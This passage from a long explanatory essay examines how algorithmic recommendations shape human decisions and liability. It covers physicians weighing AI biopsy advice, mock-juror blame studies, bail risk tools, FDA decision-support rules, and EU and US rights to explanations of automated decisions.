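|---|---|---|
| Follow the advice and biopsy all 100 | 94 × 1 = 94 | 94 |
| Reject the advice and biopsy none | 6 × 9 = 54 | 6 × (9 + 9) = 108 |

Following the advice is 14 units better for her and 40 units worse for her patients. She has read the evidence correctly and does not trust the network too much. She already knows that the 15% is too high for these patients, so a better explanation of it would not help. She would make the same choice for any extra loss above about 6.7 units.

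The default can also lead to too few biopsies. If the network advised against a biopsy, and a needless one then carried an extra penalty of 1 unit for her, her threshold would rise from 10% to 2/11 (about 18%). A patient with a 15% risk would not get a biopsy he should have. However, fear of lawsuits probably encourages needless biopsies more than it discourages needed ones. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that most claims in a UK review of litigation against radiologists alleged that they had missed a tumour or diagnosed it late.

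McLaughlin and Spiess prove that people follow recommendations more often as the cost of rejecting them rises. If the cost is high enough, they reject a recommendation only when they are certain it is wrong. In extreme cases they would make better decisions with no recommendation, because they stop acting on information they have and the algorithm lacks. The effect tends to be greatest in uncertain cases, where the physician's own knowledge should often matter most.

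One remedy is to give the recommendation that is riskier to reject less often. The hospital might set the software to recommend a biopsy only when the risk of cancer is above 13%, even though 10% would be the right threshold if the software made the decision. Another is to give no recommendation in borderline cases, so the physician decides without a default. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the software could sometimes withhold the risk score too, if she would treat a bare 15% as a recommendation. That would deprive her of information, and it could look terrible in court if the patient's lawyer found out that the hospital had calculated a risk of cancer and hidden it from her.

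In the model, the decision-maker weighs the evidence correctly, so any extra pressure to follow the advice makes her decisions worse. Many people don't weigh it correctly. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. Making those judges more reluctant to override the algorithm might have improved their decisions.

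### Evidence from bail decisions

Kentucky's bail reform makes it possible to separate the two effects in the model, because many judges already knew defendants' risk levels when the state added its recommendation. Albright reasons that the recommendation should have changed nothing if judges used it only as information. If it also reduced the consequences they faced for a lenient mistake, they should have become more lenient, but only with low- and moderate-risk defendants.

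The second prediction was right, since lenient decisions did not rise for high-risk defendants as they did for everyone else. Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the 14-point cut-off. Before the law, those just below the cut-off were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to receive a lenient decision, partly because they had a lower risk label and fewer of them had felony convictions. Afterwards, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is large compared with the 16% rate of lenient decisions for defendants just above the cut-off.

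This is good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information about risk, but weaker evidence that judges were protecting themselves. Some may have followed the recommendation because legislators had written it into law, and Albright had no direct data on judges' motives. She supports the liability explanation with examples from elsewhere. The Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal after a person released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics pointed out that the bail had not matched the risk assessment. A school therapist said "and you're just going to let them go?" when describing what it would be like to disregard a high-risk warning.

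Albright also cites Hausman's study of US immigration detention, in which release rates fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their software. They changed the software's risk predictions at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from removing the recommendations.

A recommendation that changes decisions may still have little effect on what happens to people. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that risk-assessment reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on how many low-risk offenders went to jail, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. Albright measured whether judges required money for release. Some defendants could have paid for their release anyway, so dropping that requirement does not always change who is jailed.

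### How mock jurors judge doctors

Whether a physician has reason to fear rejecting an AI system's advice depends on how other people would judge the decision. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked a representative sample of American adults to imagine themselves as jurors. In the scenario, a physician is treating a woman with ovarian cancer. Depending on the version, an AI system recommends the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The physician either follows the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

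In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new groups of American and German adults. They also recruited 248 physicians from German academic hospitals, because German courts usually rely on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries. The table shows the average ratings; higher numbers mean less blame.

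| What the physician did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted advice to give the nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give the nonstandard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

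(Tacconelli and colleagues print the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

All four groups judged physicians more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. But in the United States the gap was 1.90 points in the first experiment and 0.71 in the second, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Rejecting nonstandard advice and reverting to standard care did not significantly protect physicians in any group, and participants in the first experiment rated it slightly worse than accepting the advice. These results give little support to legal scholars' worry that physicians who followed unusual AI advice would expose themselves to lawsuits.

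Radiologists face a similar risk when they overlook or dismiss something that an AI has flagged. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. In the brain-bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI. That share fell only to half when the AI had also missed the bleed, but rose to nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

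When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's all-clear results were mistaken reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein thinks people otherwise tend to assume AI is nearly perfect.

### The safer choice and the better choice

The mock-juror studies suggest that when an AI recommends standard treatment or flags a possible abnormality, following it is safer for the doctor if the patient is harmed, but they do not show that following it is better for patients. In every story in these experiments, the patient has already been harmed. As Tobia and colleagues point out, a physician making a decision also has to consider how likely each choice is to cause harm.

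Suppose that following standard advice would harm ten of every 100 patients, and that jurors would blame the physician in 40% of those cases. Rejecting it would harm only six, but jurors would blame her in 70% of those cases. If every harmed patient sued, she would lose 4 cases by following the advice and 4.2 by rejecting it, so following it would be slightly safer for her even though it would harm four more patients. If rejecting it harmed only five patients, she would lose 3.5 cases, and rejecting it would be safer for both her and her patients. With these blame rates, rejecting the advice is legally safer only if it prevents more than about 43% of the harm.

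The conflict is probably worse with AI flags. A radiologist who follows up every flag may send many healthy people for further tests, but few of them will be injured seriously enough to sue. Her caution might be hard to distinguish from good practice, even when she was confident that the AI was wrong.

A doctor's procedure can also affect how jurors see her. In March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues published a second experiment in *Nature Health*. Its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gives a sample of 282. In the case described by AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. Participants were told that the radiologist had read the scan either once or twice.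 According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of those told of one reading found the radiologist at fault, compared with 53% of those told of two.

AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. This explanation is odd, because the radiologist had disagreed with the AI. Jurors may instead have taken the second reading as a sign of care. The patient's outcome was the same with one reading or two, so participants seem to have given the radiologist credit for the procedure. This is encouraging for those who want doctors to answer for how they decide. But hospitals could also adopt double reading because it looks good to jurors. Bernstein and colleagues expect it to reduce automation bias, but their experiment did not test this.

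In real trials, unlike in these experiments, jurors deliberate together after hearing expert witnesses for both sides. Most malpractice claims settle before a verdict, although lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind. The law professor Sara Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that the safest way to use AI for now is to confirm one's own judgement. That advice works well until the AI disagrees, because the physician must then either change her mind or leave a record of rejecting a warning.

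### Blame without control

A physician can be easy to blame even when she had little influence over what went wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person operating a technology absorbs the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying manually at high altitude, lost control. Elish argues that accounts focusing on the pilots' errors leave out how automation had changed their job and weakened their skills.

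Lawton and colleagues (2024) apply a similar argument to medicine in *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*. They criticise the usual arrangement, in which an AI makes a recommendation, a clinician checks that it seems sensible, and the clinician is liable if it harms the patient, even though she lacks enough understanding or practical control of how the AI reached it. Lawton and colleagues also worry that this arrangement leaves clinicians less room for what they do best, working out with patients what matters to them.

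Many clinicians expect to be blamed. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* imagined relying on a machine for a patient who then died by suicide, and concluded, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". Others disagreed about whether a doctor, a hospital or a developer would be liable for a flawed recommendation. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a harmful AI result, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable.

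Governments often rely on the same arrangement. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee algorithms. He argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect, because they defer to bad advice and often override good advice. He also thinks the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms seem acceptable and by shifting responsibility to front-line staff from the agencies and companies that chose the algorithms. Before an agency put an algorithm into use, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

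Human oversight can succeed, as the results of the MASAI screening trial show. Green wants this kind of evidence, but most hospitals that ask physicians to check a network have nothing comparable for their own procedures.

There are still good reasons to keep one person answerable. A patient needs someone who can listen to his objections, give him reasons and cancel the biopsy, and a committee or a software company can't easily do that at the bedside. If everyone involved shares responsibility, each person may assume that someone else has checked. The physician also sometimes has control over the decision, and then she is not a crumple zone. In the example of the fungal scars, she knew that the network was wrong about her patient and had the authority to reject its advice, so it is fair to ask why she didn't. It would be much less fair if the hospital had given her two minutes per patient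 and no record of where each one grew up.

A physician can be held accountable without being liable for every mistake. Supporters of shared liability would make hospitals answer for the software they choose and the time they allow for checking it, and developers answer for defects and for limits they failed to disclose. The physician would remain liable for her own careless work. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) points out that liability influences hospitals and developers as well as physicians, so how courts divide it could affect which tools are available.

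Sharing could also improve the physician's decisions. In the worked example, she ordered needless biopsies because she faced an extra penalty of 9 units for missing a cancer after going against the advice. If the hospital took on half of that penalty whenever she had recorded good reasons for disagreeing, her biopsy threshold would rise from 5.3% to 1/(1 + 9 + 4.5), or 6.9%. She would then decline the biopsy for a patient with a 6% risk, as she should. The hospital would not have to protect her if she had failed to look at the scan.

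Making developers liable requires more care. A developer that had to pay for missed cancers but not for needless biopsies would have a reason to lower the software's threshold from 10% to, say, 5%. The software would then recommend many more biopsies, and the physician would have to reject the needless ones at her own risk.

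## What do law and professional rules require?

Liability usually arises only after someone is harmed. Other rules apply as soon as a professional uses a system's recommendation, and they differ on who should get an explanation. An American rule on medical software is the closest to the physician's problem. It depends on whether a professional can check the basis for a recommendation herself.

### The American test of independent review

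The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and it treats much diagnostic software as a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some of the software that supports clinical decisions. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*, software is exempt if it meets four criteria:

- its developers do not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern from a measuring system such as a heart monitor;
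- it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline;
- it supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- it enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that the developers do not intend her to "rely primarily" on them in deciding about an individual patient.

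The physician's network fails the first criterion because it analyses a CT scan, so no explanation, however good, could exempt it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 6 January and corrected on 29 January, lists finding the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule as an example of image analysis.

Software that loses the exemption can still be sold if its developer meets the FDA's requirements for devices, which can include clearance or approval before sale. In effect, the FDA checks the software when a professional can't check its recommendations herself. This is close to what Schmidt and Blatt want from independent certifiers, and it gives some legal support to the view that validation can replace explanation. But clearance can be weaker evidence than it sounds, because many devices are cleared as substantially equivalent to one already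 on sale, and showing equivalence doesn't require a trial like MASAI.

If the hospital instead combined a measuring network with a readable score sheet, the network would still be a device. The score sheet might be exempt, because the FDA counts radiologists' reports and summaries of findings from legally marketed imaging software as medical information. If one product included both, the FDA could not regulate the exempt part as a device, but it could consider how that part affected the safety of the rest.

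### One recommendation or several

The statute refers to "recommendations", but the FDA reads the term narrowly. In its view, the software must give professionals information and options without replacing or directing their judgement. A list of options qualifies as a recommendation, whether or not it is in order of priority, but a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" does not.

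In its January guidance, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce the requirements for devices when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy, called enforcement discretion, is less secure than an exemption because the agency can change it without asking Congress to change the law.

Suppose the score sheet displayed only the word "biopsy". For many nodules, repeating the scan in three months is also reasonable, so the developers could not easily claim that only one option was appropriate. They would have to list the alternatives, which the physician needs anyway. Ranking them could still mislead the physician. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, a wrong diagnosis at the top of a list easily misled radiologists, so the FDA's rule favours a format that may make some errors more likely.

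The guidance gives pairs of examples to show how a small change can end the FDA's leniency:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA does |
|---|---|
| Software predicts future heart and circulatory problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | It predicts them for the next 24 hours, or uses genetic variants whose relevance nobody has established |
| Software directs patients with chronic low back pain to conservative care or to a surgeon | It does this for acute back pain after an injury |
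| Software estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | It predicts death during the operation from near real-time measurements, to guide urgent care |
| Software drafts a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | It analyses the image to produce the findings |

The changes in the right-hand column concern the type of data, the evidence behind it and the time available to the professional, not the quality of the explanation.

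### Urgent decisions

The FDA does not think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can pass the test of independent review, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. A program that raises an alarm when it finds signs of sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, even if it gives excellent reasons. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, explains that the FDA previously put this limit under the criterion on recommendations. Moving it changed little about which software the agency regulates.

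The FDA bases the limit partly on automation bias, which it defines as people's tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. It counts errors of both commission and omission, as the flight-simulator studies did, and says urgency makes the bias worse. The agency also considers how much of the task the software automates.

Covington points out that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". The FDA's examples make the extreme cases clear, but one is puzzling. In that example, a program that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from readings such as daily heart rate counts as time-critical, but the FDA doesn't specify how far ahead the program predicts. A needle biopsy for a slow-growing nodule probably wouldn't count.

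A physician can also lack time because her hospital gives her 60 scans to read in a morning. The guidance focuses on how urgent the decision is, so software for less urgent decisions could pass even if its users were always rushed. The statute partly addresses this by letting the FDA withdraw the exemption if it finds that the software is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, after giving the public at least 30 days to comment. In deciding whether to do so, the FDA must consider whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for a recommendation, and the environment in which they use the software.

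### Could a deep network pass?

To pass the test of independent review, the FDA recommends that developers tell the professional:

- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients;
- which medical information it needs, why that information is relevant and how good it has to be;
- how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data they used, the results of clinical studies, and any groups of patients for whom performance was untested or varied widely;
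- what is known and unknown about this patient, such as a missing or unexpected value in the record.

Developers should give this information in plain language, however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary. They should put the most relevant points first to avoid overloading the reader. They may choose another approach if it lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendation.

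The guidance doesn't rule out neural networks, and it mentions machine learning as one approach that a developer might describe. But one example shows how a network could count as a device. The software in the example uses a patient's record and her latest mammogram report to list options for follow-up. Its developers trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and report how well it performs, and its users have plenty of time. The FDA still classes it as a device because the professional doesn't learn which information the software considered or which key variables influenced the recommendation, and she doesn't learn enough about the data to judge whether the results apply to her patients.

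Developers of a deep network could easily list its inputs and give the details of the data, but identifying the key variables is harder. They might add SHAP credits, but those change with the reference patient. The FDA does not specify how developers should identify the key variables or prove that they have identified the right ones.

Whether a physician can review the "basis" for a network's recommendation depends on what the word means. She can't review how the network combined its inputs, but she can often review the evidence for the recommended action. The FDA describes software that ranks cancer drugs by their results in clinical studies. It passes because the professional gets the full study reports, the grounds for the ranking, and a note of which studies best match her patient. A similar program for depression fails because it omits the full reports and doesn't identify the closest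 matches. A neural network could search for the studies in the cancer example, and the professional would not need to know how it found them in order to review them.

A deep network can therefore probably pass the American test when it leads the professional to evidence that she can assess, but not when its own estimate is the main evidence. Suppose a network calculated a 15% risk of cancer from several hundred items in a patient's record, and no study or guideline supported that figure. The physician could read about how the network was validated, but she would still be relying primarily on the network. Like Buijsman's proposal, the test is easiest to pass when the professional least needs the software. Failing it has milder consequences, though, since the FDA may still allow the network to be sold as a device.

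The legal test also concerns what developers intend, and physicians may behave differently. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors could check the AI's citations but still sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones. The FDA suggests that some developers may need to test their software's usability. Including some wrong recommendations would make these usability tests more informative, because they would show whether professionals use the information provided to catch errors.

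Under this rule, the developer owes the information to the professional. The rule doesn't require the developer to inform the patient directly, but the physician must still obtain the patient's informed consent. Calling the output a recommendation doesn't by itself help the developer, because the FDA looks at what the software does. But software that actually leaves the choice to the professional can avoid duties that apply to software that directs the professional.

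### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

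An organisation might hope to avoid Article 22 by calling its output advice. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, similarly argued that its customers made the actual decisions. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for her data, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets.

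The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried that treating only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because the credit agency would have no duty to explain the score and the bank generally would not have the information to explain it.

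The Court did not specify how often a bank must follow a score before the bank counts as drawing strongly on it. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores clearly does, but the case is harder to judge if its staff examine other evidence and lend to 40 of them. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. A case with different evidence could therefore end differently.

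The Court was considering credit agencies, so how far its reasoning extends to hospitals is uncertain. A physician who measures the nodule, looks for older scans and often disagrees with the network is clearly making the decision, but one who orders a biopsy for nearly everyone above the threshold looks more like the German banks. Under existing European guidelines on Article 22, token human involvement is not enough, and whoever reviews the output needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

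A hospital that booked biopsies automatically would also need to meet a stricter rule for health data. Even where Article 22 allows solely automated decisions, it generally forbids basing them on health data unless the patient has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. In either case, the hospital needs suitable safeguards. Leaving the decision to the physician lightens the hospital's duties under Article 22 only if she actually makes it.

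### What Europeans can ask to know

The CJEU considered what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it provided even suggested that she was creditworthy.

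An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted her to receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The CJEU instead held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this requirement. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the agency had used and contest the result. The agency had to provide it even if the system was complex.

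The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it suits the legal standard well because a company can produce it by running the model itself again. Using a simplified copy of the model is riskier because the standard requires the explanation to be faithful to the procedure "actually applied". If the copy approves an applicant whom the model refused, it plainly doesn't describe that procedure.

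A counterfactual may still be a poor basis for a challenge. If the woman learns only that she would have passed with a higher income, she doesn't know whether the cut-off was reasonable. She can object to the use of addresses, however, if she learns that she would have passed at a different address.

Companies owe an explanation to the person affected by a decision, and they cannot withhold it entirely by claiming trade secrecy. They must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides what the person may see.

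### The AI Act after the Omnibus

The right in the Austrian case applies to solely automated decisions. The EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person uses an AI's output. The three articles that matter most here apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

| Article | Who has the duty | Who benefits | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | The provider, usually the developer | The person overseeing the system | To design the system so that she can understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it |
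| 26 | The deployer, such as a bank or hospital | The overseer and the people affected | To give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it; for the uses listed in Annex III, to tell people that the system is helping to decide about them |
| 86 | The deployer | The person affected | To explain, on request, the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |

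Article 14 specifically mentions systems that provide recommendations, and it requires designers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since errors in the advice still lowered physicians' scores in the Pakistani trial, even though they had AI training. The power to override is more useful, as long as the deployer gives people enough time to use it.

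Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide for deployers, explains that Article 86 covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those that serve as safety components in infrastructure such as roads and water supplies. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment and the assessment of creditworthiness. April, the job applicant in the earlier example, could therefore ask Herbert's company for an explanation even though Herbert made the final decision. The company would still have to provide one if it called the ranking a recommendation. Herbert might find it hard to describe the system's role honestly if he no longer knew what he had thought before he saw the ranking, so a record of his first opinion would help.

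The physician's patient would probably have no right to an explanation under Article 86, although someone refused a small loan could demand one. A network that reads scans would normally be high-risk because it is a medical device, and medical devices come under Annex I, which Article 86 does not cover. National rules on informed consent give the patient other rights, but they concern the risks and benefits of the biopsy more than the role of the software.

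These duties will also apply later than lawmakers originally planned. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the Omnibus postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The requirements for Annex I systems now start in August 2028. Some older systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

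Articles 14 and 26 are clearly among the postponed provisions, but it is less certain whether Article 86 is. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new dates as covering sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. A borrower might therefore argue that her right to an explanation began in August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the rules that class a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so a bank could reply that no system yet has that status. Courts may have to settle the point if anyone brings a case before December 2027.

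### Reasons for borrowers and defendants

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a rejected applicant is entitled to a statement of the specific principal reasons. The lender can't just say that she failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach the required score. The duty applies whether a person, a model or both made the decision, so calling the model's output a recommendation doesn't reduce it. The reasons must come from the stage at which she was rejected, whether that was the scoring or an employee's later assessment.

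The official commentary on Regulation B allows lenders to choose the reasons in different ways. They can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose she gets 20 points for income and 15 for credit history:

| Comparison group | Average points for income | Average points for credit history | Her largest shortfall |
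|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who only just passed | 30 | 20 | Income, by 10 points |
| All applicants | 32 | 35 | Credit history, by 20 points |

Both answers are lawful, and they differ for the same reason that SHAP credits change with the reference patient. A lender can reduce the problem by listing both factors, though the commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A deep network has no separate points to compare, so the lender needs another way to identify the principal reasons, and the reasons it gives must still be the actual ones.

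The borrower gets less than Górski would want. A lender can give "length of employment" as a reason for refusing her without explaining how or why it counted against her. She may be able to correct a mistake in her employment record, but she doesn't get an argument that the refusal was justified.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin man challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had referred to his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The developer treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Reports that contain the scores must warn judges about the secret weighting, the tool's reliance on group data, and concerns about its accuracy for minority defendants. Judges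 who use the scores must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

The tool was acceptable largely because it was only advisory, so in this case calling it advisory did reduce the duty to explain it. In exchange, the judge must give the defendant and any higher court her own reasons. Those reasons might not show how the score affected the sentence. Suppose a judge would have imposed five years without the score but imposes six after seeing it. The seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record might on their own support anything from four to seven years. Her written reasons would be sound, and a higher court could not detect the extra year. If she had recorded a provisional sentence before seeing the score, the record would show the change.

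### Reasons from officials

American courts generally judge a federal agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it acted, a principle from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The agency's lawyers cannot save the decision with reasons they think of later. If an official approves a network's recommendation without knowing why it is right, a post-hoc explanation computed for the lawsuit comes too late to justify the decision.

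Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, reports that federal agencies have listed 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". He says outsiders need to know both the reasons, evidence and trade-offs behind a government decision and which official or institution is responsible for it. He proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each system they use, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Under his proposal, an agency would have to follow a new legal process if an update effectively changed the rule the system applies. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards.

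Caputo expects audits to cost less than reviewing each decision in detail, because one audit can support many decisions. His plan would give courts much better evidence about a system's reliability, and its rule on updates addresses the problem of software that changes after its trial. But the plan has the same weakness as any track record, because a woman who has lost her disability benefit would learn little from it about her own case.

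Agencies can also monitor the officials who use the systems. The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that an official rejects, but it is easy to misread. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 100 are wrong. One official overrides exactly those 100. Another overrides 100 at random, which on average corrects 10 errors and adds 90, leaving 180. Both have an override rate of 10%, but the second official would have done better to accept every recommendation. A rate near zero is more informative if the system is known to make errors. In Europe, such a rate might also help an applicant argue that the system's output was the real decision.

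An agency can tell the two officials apart through random audits, in which a reviewer who has not seen the recommendation decides a sample of cases again, including some in which the official agreed with the system. The agency can also require written reasons for the decision itself, whether or not it follows the recommendation. Kentucky instead asked judges for a reason when they departed from the recommendation. Even a very short reason takes some effort, so this rule makes agreement the easier choice. Requiring reasons for every decision removes that advantage, but officials may resort to stock phrases, so the audits are still necessary.

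### What doctors have to write down

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors, said in April 2024 that a doctor who follows an AI's recommendation should be ready to explain why. If she simply carries it out, she may fall short of the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should document her reasons and be prepared to defend them if the patient comes to harm.

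The statement is nonbinding guidance for state boards. In practice, the doctor must explain her rationale to the board, although patients and courts may later see what she wrote. Calling the output a recommendation doesn't reduce her duty, because the statement already assumes that she is free to accept or reject it.

Judging a doctor by her rationale instead of the patient's outcome is a good principle, and it fits the evidence on accountability. The unequal treatment of agreement and disagreement is a drawback, because a doctor who follows the network only has to be ready to explain herself, while one who rejects it has to create a record that a patient's lawyer could use. This gives a doctor who already expects more blame for rejecting advice another reason to accept it. Boards could correct the imbalance by asking for a short note in both cases whenever the recommendation significantly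 influenced the decision.

Some newer rules are binding but require less. Since September 2025, a Texas law has allowed health practitioners to use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations, if they review the records it creates according to the Texas Medical Board's standards. They must also tell patients they are using it. A patient in Texas would therefore learn that a network had contributed to the decision about his nodule, but the law does not require the physician to tell him why the network recommended a biopsy or why she agreed.
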